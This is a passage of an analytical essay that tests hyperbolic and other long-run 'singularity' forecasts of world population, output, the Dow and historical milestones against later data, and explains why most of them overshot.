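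The Dow offers a clearer test of the 2001 forecast than population does, because its growth had not slowed when Johansen and Sornette wrote. At its average pace since 2000, the index would stand at about 210,000 points in early 2053, when their preferred curve approaches 80 billion. If the Dow continues at that pace until after 2062, the end of their margin, with no lasting break in the trend, the change of regime that the date is supposed to mark will not have happened in the index.

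## Korotayev's dates for world output and the pace of history

Johansen and Sornette expected growth in world output to keep accelerating until the middle of this century. Korotayev and Malkov fitted a hyperbola to different output estimates and got a much earlier singularity date, Saturday 23 July 2005. It had already passed when their paper appeared, and they offered it partly as a joke. They wrote that von Foerster could have announced an "economic doomsday" too if he had had output figures in 1960.

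Andrey Korotayev, who models long-run history at the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, later fitted the same kind of curve to lists of turning points in the history of life and humanity. Those fits gave the dates 2027 and 2029.

### Infinite output in July 2005

The output figures are Maddison's estimates for the years 1 to 1973, which he published in 2001. The best-fitting curve is

G = 17,355,487/(2005.56 − t)²,

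where G is world output in billions of 1990 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries. This is a hyperbola with k = 2, so the growth rate is 2/(2005.56 − t), or 3.6% in 1950 and 6.1% in 1973. Its R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, is 0.9986.

A simple hyperbola has an R² of 0.9956 and becomes infinite in 1987. Korotayev and Malkov preferred the first curve because it fits better, but its R² is only 0.3 percentage points higher, and the two dates are 18 years apart.

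R² is also a poor guide to how well the curve describes most of those two thousand years. For the year 1, the curve gives output of $4.3 billion, while Maddison's estimate is $102.5 billion, 24 times as much. This $98 billion difference barely affects R² because it is tiny compared with the 1973 output of $16 trillion.

According to Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Rein Taagepera found a singularity in 2005 using the output estimates available in 1976. Taagepera published the date in advance, under the title "Crisis around 2005 A.D.?"

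### Population and surplus

Korotayev and Malkov also built a model to explain why output should follow a squared hyperbola. They divide output per person into two parts. The first is the amount people need to keep their numbers steady, which they put at $440 a year. The rest is surplus, S, which was only about $4 per person in the year 1. The model has two equations:

dN/dt = aSN

dS/dt = bNS

In the first equation, the growth rate of population is proportional to the surplus, because better food, sanitation and health care reduce deaths. In the second, the growth rate of the surplus is proportional to population because, as Kremer argued, more people means more inventors.

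As both grow, S becomes roughly proportional to N. Replacing S with a multiple of N in the first equation gives the simple hyperbola for population. Total surplus is S times N, so it grows like the square of that hyperbola, which gives k = 2. In early centuries nearly all output was subsistence rather than surplus, which partly explains why the squared curve is so far off in the year 1.

The model implies that population and output become infinite on the same day, but the separate fits give 2005 for output and 2014 for population. The published simulation starts from Maddison's figures for the year 1 and reportedly matches world output with an R² of 0.9986, but with the constants printed in the paper, population and output become infinite around the year 1600. Reducing the constant *a* by about a fifth moves the date to around 2000, so the printed value is probably a mistake.

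The first equation fits data up to 1973 well, with a correlation of 0.96 between surplus per person and population growth. But Korotayev and Malkov found that the correlation dropped to zero once world output per person passed about $3,000 and became strongly negative above about $3,700, as people in richer countries had fewer children. World output per person was about $4,100 by 1973, so one half of the feedback loop had reversed before the end of the data used to fit the curve.

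### How the curve did after 1973

The curve uses no data after 1973, so later years are a held-out test. The next table compares the curve with Maddison's later estimates and with an exponential that starts from actual output in 1973 and grows at 4.9% a year, the average growth rate for 1950–1973. Amounts are in trillions of 1990 dollars.

| Year | Curve | Exponential at 4.9% | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
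| 1980 | 26.6 | 22.4 | 20 |
| 1990 | 71.7 | 36 | 27 |
| 2000 | 561 | 58 | 37 |

The curve was a third too high after seven years and 15 times the actual figure after 27. For 2000 it implies output of about $92,000 per person worldwide, against an actual figure of about $6,000. The exponential was also too high in every row, but its error in 2000 was under 60%. The simple hyperbola was further off than either, giving $32.6 trillion for 1980.

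The fall in population growth after the early 1970s explains only part of the failure, because the second equation failed too. World population rose from 3.9 billion in 1973 to 6.1 billion in 2000, so the growth rate of the surplus per person should have risen by more than half. Instead, growth in output per person fell from about 2.9% a year between 1950 and 1973 to about 1.4% between 1973 and 2000. Some of the earlier growth was temporary recovery from the Second World War, but growth in output per person still did not speed up as the population rose.

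The World Bank's figures show the same break in total output. Growth averaged a little over 5% a year in the 1960s and about 4% in the 1970s, then close to 3% in each of the next four decades. World output fell in 2009 and 2020. It grew about 6% in 2021, the fastest since 1973, but growth was back to around 3% by 2023. The International Monetary Fund, which gives more weight to China and India, reports somewhat higher rates for the 2000s and 2010s. In October 2025 it forecast 3.1% growth for 2026.

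Since the 1970s, the growth of world output has looked more exponential than hyperbolic. Output has grown at a fairly steady 3% a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. On the fitted curve, it would have doubled about nine and a half years after 1973.

Korotayev and Malkov do not dispute this. They say that the hyperbolic growth of both population and output ended in the early 1970s, and apply their equations only to the period before. Korotayev later named 1973 as the turning point. In 2005 he had put the end of hyperbolic population growth earlier, because he found that population began to diverge from the hyperbolic curve after 1962–63.

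That is a reasonable position as a description of the past, but choosing 1973 as the last year required hindsight, because nobody then could have known that growth would slow almost immediately. Ending the fit in 1973 keeps the slowdown out of the data and also makes the held-out test as hard as possible. A forecaster with the same data would have had a nearly perfect R² and a forecast that went badly wrong within a decade.

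### Turning points and the time between them

The dates 2027 and 2029 come from lists of major events, a different kind of data. In 2002 and 2003 Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant, published a list of "canonical milestones" from the Big Bang to the Internet. The inventor Ray Kurzweil used this list, without the Big Bang, in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* to argue that change is accelerating towards a technological singularity in 2045. In Moscow the physicist Alexander Panov independently compiled a list of 20 "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the information revolution of 1950.

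Korotayev turned each list into a series of rates by dividing one by the number of years from each turning point to the next. On Modis's list, the industrial revolution is 225 years before 2000, and modern physics, the next turning point, is 100 years before. The gap is 125 years, so the rate at the industrial revolution is 1/125, or 0.008 turning points a year. The last event on a list has no rate, because nobody knows when the next one will come.

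For the list that Kurzweil used, Korotayev found

rate = 2.054/(2029 − t),

with an R² of 0.9989. Panov's list gave nearly the same formula, with 1.886 on top, a singularity date of 2027 and an R² of 0.9991. Kurzweil had called the acceleration exponential, but an exponential curve fits his own data badly. Its R² is 0.28, according to Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History*, a set of slides.

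Under the first formula, the wait for the next turning point is slightly less than half the time remaining until 2029. The table applies this rule to the latest events on the list.

| Turning point | Year | Years to the next | Years according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero and decimals, fall of Rome | 560 | 901 | 715 |
| Renaissance, printing press | 1461 | 314 | 277 |
| Industrial revolution | 1775 | 125 | 124 |
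| Modern physics, cars, radio | 1900 | 50 | 63 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 38 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | unknown | 17 |

R² is almost perfect even though errors of 12% to 26% are common. The gaps on the list range from six billion years down to 45 years, and an error of 20% is hardly visible on a logarithmic scale that covers eight powers of ten.

### How a list can produce its own singularity

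Suppose a historian lists events that happened 1,600, 800, 400, 200 and 100 years ago. The gap after each event is half its age, so the rate of events per year is 2 divided by that age. That is Korotayev's formula, with a singularity when the historian compiled the list. Any events with the same spacing would give the same result.

People tend to space events in this way when they summarise a long history. A list covering billions of years may include only one event from a hundred million years of the age of dinosaurs, but it is unlikely to leave out both the printing press and the steam engine. Recent events are better recorded and seem more important. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) suggests that the crowding of events near the present in his own data may be "simply a matter of perception". Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important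 as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years.

Modis's method makes the problem worse. He collected 302 events from 15 timelines and sorted them into periods whose length increased roughly in proportion to their age. He then used the clusters of events as his canonical milestones. Longer periods for older events tend to produce longer gaps between older milestones, which is the pattern Korotayev then found.

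The timelines were also weaker than their endorsement by famous scientists might suggest. Modis says only 12 of the 15 were independent. One came without dates, so he supplied them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. A third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

Korotayev shared some of these doubts. He had many complaints about how Modis and Panov chose, described and dated their events, and he took the lists seriously only after both gave almost the same equation. His main argument is that the lists are independent. Panov used 30 sources, mostly Russian, and Modis used 11, with none in common. Only one event, the origin of life, has nearly the same name and date on both lists, and they overlap little between 400 million and 150,000 years ago.

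This independence is weaker evidence than it seems. If the acceleration were in the events themselves, two careful lists should agree on what most of those events were. When two lists of largely different events give the same curve, a better explanation is that both compilers tended to choose more events from recent times, which they could do even when working from different books.

The high R² is also very weak evidence for the date. For 22 of the 26 rates on the list Kurzweil used, moving the singularity from 2000 to 2029 changes the time remaining by 2% or less. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the last four gaps, which depend on choices such as whether to count the Internet as a turning point. Panov's final gap ends in 1991 with the collapse of the Communist bloc, which he treats as comparable to the arrival of oxygen in the atmosphere.

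Other calculations from the same lists give widely different dates. In Panov's own formula, the time left until the singularity shrinks by a constant factor of about 2.67 from one turning point to the next. According to Korotayev's slides, this formula gives 2004 for Panov's whole list and 2064 for the human part alone. Korotayev's fit to the same list gives 2027. The historian Henry Adams made similar calculations in 1909 and got 1921 from one and 2025 from another.

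### The link with population

Korotayev has one argument that depends less on the choice of events. In Panov's formula, the intervals between turning points shrink by a constant factor. Alexey Fomin, whose calculations Korotayev reports, found that during human history world population multiplied by about 2.8 from each of Panov's turning points to the next. If population follows a simple hyperbola, each successive multiplication by the same factor takes correspondingly less time. The rate of turning points should then also follow a hyperbola, with the same singularity date as population.

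This would explain why the lists give nearly the same year as the 1960 population forecast. But it applies only to the human part of the lists, so it cannot explain the same pattern in the age of trilobites. Korotayev writes that the near-identical dates involve "a very high degree of coincidence".

If Fomin's relation still holds, it also implies that turning points on this scale are about to stop. World population was about 2.5 billion in 1950, the date of Panov's information revolution. It reached 2.8 times that figure, or 7 billion, around 2010, so another turning point should have arrived about then. The next would need almost 20 billion people, roughly twice the peak that the UN projects.

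### Korotayev's slowdown

Korotayev reads the singularity date, 2027 or 2029, as an inflection point where acceleration gives way to a long slowdown. He does not expect an explosion of technology then. He models this on population, whose growth began to slow decades before its own singularity date. He thinks technological and economic change had also begun to slow by the 1970s, and he cites a range of studies of innovation and growth.

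The slowdown in population and output is real, but the lists provide almost no evidence that turning points are slowing down too. The gaps between the last turning points listed are still shrinking, and in the fitted formula their rate rises without limit. Korotayev takes the inflection from other data. His reading also shares a weakness with Johansen and Sornette's, because it counts a slowdown that began around 1973 as confirming a date more than fifty years later.

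Korotayev has since changed his dates. In an interview with IQ.HSE, a magazine of the Higher School of Economics, he said that a singularity had already occurred in 2018 and that the world was now decelerating. He expected another wave of acceleration from 2030, with a singularity in 2106, give or take 20 to 30 years. In a study first published in 2020, Grinin and colleagues explain such waves by very long cycles, in which a period of breakthrough inventions gives way to one of rapid improvement and wide adoption. Technology could then slow down and speed up again, whereas the 2018 reading included only a single inflection. The cycles also make the theory harder to refute, since either a faster or a slower pace in the 2030s could be part of one.

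### Modis's bell curve

Modis objects to what Kurzweil did with his list of milestones. In his view, nothing in nature grows exponentially for long, and every process that seems to is in the early part of an S-curve, such as the logistic. The rate of change along an S-curve follows a bell curve, so he fits a bell curve to his milestones instead of a curve that goes to infinity.

Modis fits essentially the same quantity as Korotayev. He defines a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all milestones are equally important, so the change is inversely proportional to the gap. Korotayev plots this quantity against the year, while Modis plots it against the milestone's number in the sequence. Modis's choice turns Korotayev's hyperbola into an ordinary exponential, because the rate rises by the same factor from each milestone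 to the next.

In 2012 Modis compared the exponential curve with his bell curve. The next table gives the milestones each curve predicted after the Internet, along with those that follow from Korotayev's formula up to the end of 2026.

| Curve | Milestones expected after 1995 |
|---|---|
| Modis's exponential | 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020, 2021, then infinite change soon after 2022 |
| Korotayev's hyperbola | 2012, 2020, 2024, 2026 |
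| Modis's bell | 2033, 2078 |

About twenty years after his first forecast, Modis reported in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the milestones due by 2018 under the exponential curve had appeared. He thought the one due around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he counted the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet.

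By that count the gap was 28 years. The hyperbola had predicted about 17 and the bell curve 38, so they were wrong by almost the same amount in opposite directions. The hyperbola has done worse since, because it predicted four milestones by now and Modis counts one. But the count depends on who chooses the milestones. A list that included the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition and the 2020 language model GPT-3 as separate milestones would match the hyperbola's first two dates exactly.

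Modis rebuilt his list for the 2025 paper, with 14 milestones, all from human history. He drew them from 128 events, including 25 that came from ChatGPT and that he checked and edited. Some dates changed substantially. The domestication of fire moved from 325,000 to 700,000 years ago, and the emergence of *Homo sapiens* from 555,000 to 300,000, which reversed their order. The new list still has the old problem because he again sorted the events into periods that lengthen with age.

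Modis has also moved the peak of the bell. In 2012 he placed it in the mid-1990s, but *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) puts AI at the highest point of the curve. He expects the next milestone around 2050, probably a combination of bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing, and thinks it will bring less change than AI. For this forecast he fitted a curve with three constants to 13 points, and only the last one or two of those points could show whether the rise was ending.

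S-curves have also produced poor forecasts when the levelling-off had barely begun. In a 2012 paper, Modis fitted one to world population since the year 0 and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, while his fit to the years since 1900 levelled off below 10 billion. He also set the ceilings for Internet use far too low, at 72% of the population in the United States, which he said had already been reached, and at 33% outside the United States and the European Union, which he expected within about ten years.

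## Roodman's 2020 probability forecast for world output

Most of the forecasts described so far fit a single curve to the data and treat plagues, wars and inventions only as deviations from it. David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, included such shocks in his model, so his forecast is a probability distribution over dates. He fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The median date at which output becomes infinite was 2047.

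Roodman wanted to compare a forecast drawn only from the long-run record with a common view that world growth would settle at 2.5% a year or less during this century. He did not expect infinite output.

### How shocks enter the equation

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind the essay, starts from the equation of the 1960 population forecast and adds two terms:

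dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW.

Y is world output in billions of 1990 dollars, and B equals 1/k. The term sY^(1+B) is growth from reinvestment, which speeds up as output rises if B is positive. The term δY is the steady loss as machines wear out and people forget skills. The rest is the shock, where dW is a random step that is equally likely to go up or down, whatever the earlier steps were, and σ helps set the size of the shock.

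Shocks have lasting effects because the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. A plague that shrinks output also slows growth afterwards, and an early invention speeds it up. Roodman ran the fitted equation forward 20 times from 10,000 BCE. Output became infinite by 3000 BCE in one run, and in others it was still finite in 5000 CE.

Output accelerates in this kind of model because people can invest in technology as well as in machines and schooling. In Roodman's example, an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it adds one unit of each. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to four. If the economy then adds four units of each, it triples them all, and output rises ninefold to 36. Over the next generation, output would rise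 49-fold. In economist Robert Solow's standard growth model, growth stays steady because technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of output.

Roodman borrowed the mathematics from models of share prices and chose a formula for the shocks that let him solve the equation exactly. He solved it by tracking X = Y^(−B) instead of Y. Without shocks, X would fall to zero in nearly a straight line, much as 1/N does on a simple hyperbola. The shocks make X fluctuate, so each simulated history reaches zero on a different date. In 2019 X was about 0.00207. In the fitted equation it falls by about 0.000072 a year on average, which would take it to zero in 28 or 29 years.

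### The range of dates

In Roodman's preferred fit, B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. The median date has a standard error of 8 years, which gives his 95% margin of 16 years. He had hoped that shocks would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but the chance that it never happens came out at about 1 in 10^69, assuming the equation is right. By 2019 the shocks in the model were too small to stop the acceleration and could only hasten or delay it.

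The published margin of 16 years measures only the uncertainty about the median date. Even if every constant were right, the date would still vary by chance. With the published constants, output reaches infinity between 2038 and 2062 in about 95% of simulated histories. Combining the two kinds of uncertainty gives a wider range than the published margin.

The choice of data matters too. The next table shows the four versions Roodman fitted and the growth rate each gives for an economy the size of the world's in 2019.

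| Data used | Median date | Standard error (years) | Growth rate at 2019 output |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 | 8 | 7% |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2073 | 14 | 4% |
| From 1 million BCE, one figure per decade after 1950 | 2041 | 7 | 8% |
| From 1 million BCE, yearly figures after 1950 | 2060 | 9 | 5% |

Roodman used one figure per decade because yearly figures contain recessions and recoveries that tend to cancel out. His equation treats every shock as permanent, so the yearly data could make the long-run acceleration look weaker than it is. The argument is fair, but using one figure per decade brings the forecast date forward by 26 years. It also raises the starting growth rate to 7%, although output in his series had grown by only 3.6% a year since 2010. The gap arises because the equation sets the growth rate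 from the size of the economy alone.

Errors in the ancient figures have less effect on the date. When Roodman lowered the estimates in proportion to their uncertainty, by up to 63% for the oldest, the date moved to 2050. Raising them the same way moved it to 2043. Fitting the model to population instead of output gave 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. Fitting it to output per person gave 2028, but the typical simulated history in that fit explodes before 6600 BCE, so the date deserves little weight.

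The model fitted to yearly data starting a million years ago implies that the human economy of that time had a 98% chance of never taking off. Only one of 99 simulated histories took off. Either humanity was very lucky or the model leaves out something important, and Roodman accepts that it surely leaves things out.

### The backtest

To test the model, Roodman fitted it only to data from before a given date, simulated many histories up to that date, and found where actual output ranked among them. His essay shows the results for 14 dates between 1600 and 2019. If the model were right, the ranks would be spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and a high rank at one date would not make a high rank more likely at the next.

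Output in 1820 ranked at the 95th percentile, so only about 5% of the histories simulated from earlier data had a larger economy by then. The ranks for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though the fits used for them already included the first decades of industrial growth. The ranks since 1960 have been low, and the essay highlights four low ones in a row from 1990 to 2019.

Roodman ranked each observation using the fit to the whole series and found that neighbouring ranks were correlated. Independent shocks would produce such a correlation less than 1% of the time, since they should rarely produce a run of high ranks followed by a run of low ones. The ranks passed a test for even spread, but he notes that they may have passed only because the sample was small. He concluded that the model cannot represent some episodes in history. Growth in the nineteenth century broke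 with the past, and recent growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

This weakens the forecast, because the 2047 date assumes that future shocks are independent of those of the past sixty years. If slow periods tend to last, the date should be later.

The date has also moved before. With data only up to 2000, the median forecast date for infinite output was 2031 using the preferred series and 2022, which has already passed, using DeLong's. Adding data up to 2019 moved the preferred series' median 16 years later, to 2047, which was 28 years away, compared with 31 years for the forecast from 2000. Johansen and Sornette's date for population moved later similarly.

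The fit that used data only up to 2000 can also be tested over a longer period than the years since 2019. If world output had followed a smooth hyperbola with that fit's value of B (0.595) and an infinity date of 2031, it would have grown almost fivefold between 2000 and 2019, but it actually doubled. A forecast that growth would continue at its 1990s average of 3.1% a year would have been 11% too low in 2019.

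### Growth since 2019

In Roodman's preferred model, the median path for world output rises from $74 trillion in 2019 to about $124 trillion in 2026, or 7.8% a year. According to International Monetary Fund figures, which include a forecast for 2026, actual output has grown by only about 22% since 2019, to roughly $90 trillion.

The median forecast is therefore almost 40% too high. A forecast that growth would stay at its 2010–2019 average of 3.6% would have been about 4% too high, mostly because of the pandemic. Restarting the same equation from output in 2026 moves the median date four years later, to about 2051.

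This is a poor result by the model's own probabilities, but far from a refutation. About 15% of histories simulated from 2019 have output this low or lower in 2026. If output keeps growing by 3% a year, it won't drop to about the 5th percentile of the simulations until around 2035. Six or seven years of data show that the median path was wrong, but they can't rule out a late acceleration.

The forecast is hard to refute partly because its shocks are so large. For 2020, the equation gives a 10% chance that output falls by more than 6% and a 10% chance that it rises by more than 22%. In Roodman's series, yearly growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% from 1950 to 2019. The formula that made the equation solvable ties the size of the shocks to the strength of the acceleration, and Roodman warns that this formula may misstate how random history is. If the shocks were as small as those since 1950,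 a forecast that starts at 7% growth would already have clearly failed.

Roodman takes the date as a sign that the world economy is unstable. Real inventions take time to spread, so output might become extremely large but never infinite. He considers AI the most plausible cause of such a boom. He also simulated an economy that uses up natural resources as it grows. Sunlight slowly renews the resources, which brings the take-off forward by about a thousand years, but the take-off then exhausts them and output collapses.

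The simulation shows that a model can reproduce accelerating growth without predicting endless acceleration. It also makes Roodman's broader conclusion harder to test than his date. Either a boom or a collapse would support the idea that the economy is unstable, and only many more decades of ordinary growth would count against it.

### Hanson's sequence of phases

A series of phases, each with its own constant growth rate, can also fit much the same data. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, used DeLong's output series with different population estimates for before 10,000 BCE. In Hanson's account, a small, fast-growing sector appears inside the old economy and eventually outgrows it. The simpler of his two models adds the sectors together. His preferred model also lets a new sector replace the old economy quickly or blend into it gradually. The table gives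 the preferred model's phases from the May 2000 revision.

| Phase | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE, where the data begin |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The date for industry is late because the transition is very gradual. In this model the industrial sector does not outweigh the older economy until 2020, which is why output was still taking about 15 years to double when Hanson wrote.

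The preferred model's average error is 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. Much of this advantage may come from the model's flexibility, since it has eight adjustable constants and the hyperbola has three.

Hanson dated the next phase by assuming it would arrive after about as much growth as earlier phases had produced. Counting doublings of total output gave a start date of 1976 or 1996, while counting only doublings of the dominant sector gave 2067 or 2075. When he also treated the evolution of larger animal brains as an earlier phase, he got 2072 or 2120. He concluded that a new phase would probably begin within a century, and that output might then double about every two weeks.

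Hanson's forecast allows decades of ordinary growth before a sudden change. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* similarly contrasts continuous acceleration with a path on which growth may be slower for now but a much faster phase may follow. Slow growth up to 2026 is therefore much weaker evidence against Hanson's dates than against Roodman's.

For the industrial phase, Hanson's preferred model implies growth of about 5.0% in 2000, rising to 5.7% in 2026. Actual growth has been between 3% and 4% in most years. Part of the gap comes from DeLong's series, which includes an extra allowance for better and more varied goods. According to Roodman, this allowance quadruples the growth of output between 1800 and 2000. Spread evenly over that period, it adds about 0.7 percentage points a year, too little to close the gap.

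Hanson also ran a held-out test, fitting both models to data up to 1900 and forecasting output in 2000. The simpler model predicted a 35-fold increase, impressively close to the 37-fold increase in DeLong's series, although the allowance for better goods probably accounts for about half of the actual increase. The preferred model predicted only a 22-fold increase because it put the transition to industry in 2060, forty years later than when it was fitted to the full data. Hanson concluded that his models were less reliable on timing than on growth rates, which is a good reason to distrust their dates for the next phase.

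Roodman replies that Hanson's approach also leads to a singularity if new growth phases keep occurring, since each is much faster than the last. That is correct, but it requires an endless series of phases, and the record contains only two transitions between human growth phases.

### One jump or a long acceleration

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, also from 2020, considers a simpler alternative, in which growth was slow and irregular for thousands of years, then jumped to a new level in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Roodman's statistical tests firmly reject constant exponential growth since 10,000 BCE, but they do not compare his model with one in which growth jumps once.

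Garfinkel traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to one speculative paragraph in an older book. He also used the standard population estimates up to 1700 to fit an equation in which the population growth rate depends on a power of population. He estimated the power at between roughly −0.2 and 0.5, where zero means exponential growth. This range excludes the power of 1 in Kremer's simple model and, narrowly, Roodman's 0.55. But Garfinkel considers the figures too unreliable for the result to be much evidence for or against either model.

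Whether population growth appears to speed up can depend on one guess, such as the population in the year 1. Roodman's table lists 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 168 million in the year 1 and 438 million in 1500, so growth was clearly faster after the year 1 than before it. If the figure for the year 1 were about 240 million, which is well within the range of published estimates, the growth rate would have been the same in both periods.

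Garfinkel also looked at archaeological population estimates, some of which are based on the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. He found that the best-grounded data sets were at least weakly inconsistent with hyperbolic growth, though he thought there was about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon data could not help decide the question.

In a reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were too noisy to show acceleration. But he pointed out that discarding them also removes some of the evidence against acceleration, because growth in that period was slower than a steadily accelerating model predicts. He thought continuous acceleration was the simpler hypothesis, with fewer constants to adjust. It also fits the more reliable data since 1500, when growth sped up over several centuries instead of switching from one constant rate to another.

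Garfinkel answered that a transition from farming to industry could easily take centuries and follow an irregular path. Potatoes and maize from the Americas probably gave population growth a one-off boost after 1500. He also listed seven ways farming societies differed from industrial ones, including their energy sources, education and lack of organised research. Christiano objected that a long list makes a sudden jump less likely unless something caused all seven to change together. Garfinkel offered a possible link from the economic historian Robert Allen, who argued that trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal then made labour-saving machines worth inventing.

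Garfinkel concluded that the two explanations were about equally plausible. In *A note on historical economic growth*, on Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky called the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

Roodman's check on the ancient figures does not address Garfinkel's concern that the acceleration before 1500 may not have happened. The check raised or lowered the early estimates together, which leaves most of the acceleration in place. If the Industrial Revolution was a single jump, the historical record cannot be used to predict when another would occur.

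Roodman's backtest fits that possibility fairly well, since a single jump followed by steady growth would produce high ranks in the nineteenth century and low ones later. Christiano accepted that the recent slowdown is unusual if growth accelerates continuously but ordinary if it comes in phases with constant rates, though he noted that Hanson's fitted version of the phase model also overpredicts recent growth. He did not trust the dates and probabilities from Roodman's model, and said that Roodman did not either. He answered "maybe, maybe not" to the question of whether history points to an explosion of growth soon.

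## What the forecasts share and where they differ

The main forecasts use different data and curves, but in most cases growth fell below the fitted curve long before the forecast date. A dash means there has been no clear miss.

| Forecast | Data | Curve | Date and stated error | Result so far | Cause of any miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues, 1960 | World population, years 1–1958 | Hyperbola, k = 0.99 | 2026.87 ± 5.5 years | Missed: 8.3 billion people on the day | Birth rates fell |
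| Kapitza, 1996 and 2006 | World population | Rounded-off hyperbola that levels off | Largest yearly increase in 2007, later moved to 2000 | Missed: the largest increase came in 1990 | Increases formed a long plateau instead of a sharp peak |
| Hanson, 2000 | World output since 2 million BCE | Series of exponentials | New growth phase within about a century | Open | — |
| Johansen and Sornette, 2001 | World population, years 0–1999 | Hyperbola with a wave | 2052 ± 10 years | Date open, but total 55% too high in 2025 | The wave made a lasting slowdown look temporary |
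| Johansen and Sornette, 2001 | Dow, 1790–2000 | Power law with a wave, fitted to the logarithm | 2053 | Date open, but index at half its forecast level for 2026 | Growth did not accelerate |
| Korotayev and Malkov, 2012 | World output, years 1–1973 | Hyperbola, k = 2 | July 2005 | Missed: 15 times too high in 2000 | Growth slowed after 1973 |
| Modis, 2012 | Turning points in history | Bell curve | Next turning point in 2033 | Missed by ten years: he now counts AI in 2023 | The gap was shorter than the curve allowed |
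| Korotayev, 2018 | Two lists of turning points | Simple hyperbola | 2027 and 2029 | Open | — |
| Roodman, 2020 | World output, 10,000 BCE–2019 | Hyperbola with random shocks | Median of 2047 ± 16 years | Date open, but median path almost 40% too high in 2026 | Growth stayed near 3% |
| Yakovenko, 2025 | World population since 1700 | Rounded-off hyperbola that peaks | Peak of 8.23 billion in 2030 | Date open, but total probably above the peak already | Births still far exceed deaths |

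### How the forecasts went wrong

The published margins of error did not include the main risk, which was that growth would stop following the curve. The clearest case is the 1960 paper, which gave k as 0.990 ± 0.009. Johansen and Sornette fitted the same kind of curve to a similar record and got 1.9, a difference of about a hundred times that margin. The margin did not account for different population estimates or a fall in birth rates.

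A close fit to past data did not show that a model's mechanism was right. Korotayev and Malkov's output curve accounted for 99.86% of the variation up to 1973. By then, population growth was already slower where incomes were higher, although their model assumes it is faster.

Very different mechanisms can also lead to the same equation. Yakovenko points out that his two equations for population and technology also appear in a model of financial bubbles, where the price of an asset and the money invested in it push each other up. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives hyperbolas for population and historical milestones from a general theory of growth by combination.

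*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) starts from a law in which the growth rate per person is proportional to exp(Ky), where y is population and K is a positive constant. When Ky is small, exp(Ky) is close to 1 + Ky, and this approximation leads to a hyperbola. The paper notes that the approximation fails near the singularity, where y is large. That failure doesn't explain why growth slowed, because exp(Ky) is always larger than 1 + Ky, so the full law reaches infinity sooner than the approximation does.

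The 1960 equation's decades of accuracy were little evidence that its forecast date was right. It matched the actual population almost exactly at the start of 1994, but by then it required growth of 3.0% a year, about twice the real rate. Even millennia of data may not be enough to fix the date. Yakovenko fitted one curve closely to the population from 10,000 BCE to 1700, and it becomes infinite in 3130. The yearly increase in population roughly quadrupled around 1700, and a curve fitted to the data from then to 2000 becomes infinite in 2030, eleven centuries earlier.

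Some forecasters counted a slowdown in growth as confirmation of their forecasts. Johansen and Sornette did this most openly, treating the fall in population growth since 1970 as a sign that the singularity they forecast for 2052 was near. But a slowdown can support a forecast only if the forecaster says in advance when it should begin, and Johansen and Sornette had not.

### The implied singularity date

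A simple calculation can show that a forecast is failing long before its date. On a simple hyperbola, the time left is one divided by the growth rate r, so the singularity date is

t0 = t + 1/r.

In 1965 the world's population grew by about 2.1%. Dividing 1 by 0.021 gives 48 years, so the implied singularity date was 2013. The table shows the same calculation for later years.

| Year | Growth rate | Years left (1/r) | Implied singularity date |
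|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | about 2.1% | 48 | 2013 |
| 1975 | about 1.8% | 56 | 2031 |
| 1990 | 1.76% | 57 | 2047 |
| 2000 | 1.35% | 74 | 2074 |
| 2025 | 0.84% | 119 | 2144 |

The last row matches the UN figures in DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025), which show that the world population grew by 69 million in the year to October 2025, to 8.25 billion.

The implied date moved 131 years later in 60 years. If the population were following a simple hyperbola, the date would stay the same. Under exponential growth, the growth rate r is constant and the date moves one year later each year. If it moves by more than that, the growth rate must be falling.

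This result holds even if k is not 1. If the true curve had k = 2, the calculated date would move half a year later each year, so a slow drift would not rule out hyperbolic growth. But the growth rate rises on every hyperbola, so the implied date cannot recede by more than a year per year. The drift since 1965 therefore counts against all hyperbolas, whichever pair of k and t0 is chosen to fit the past.

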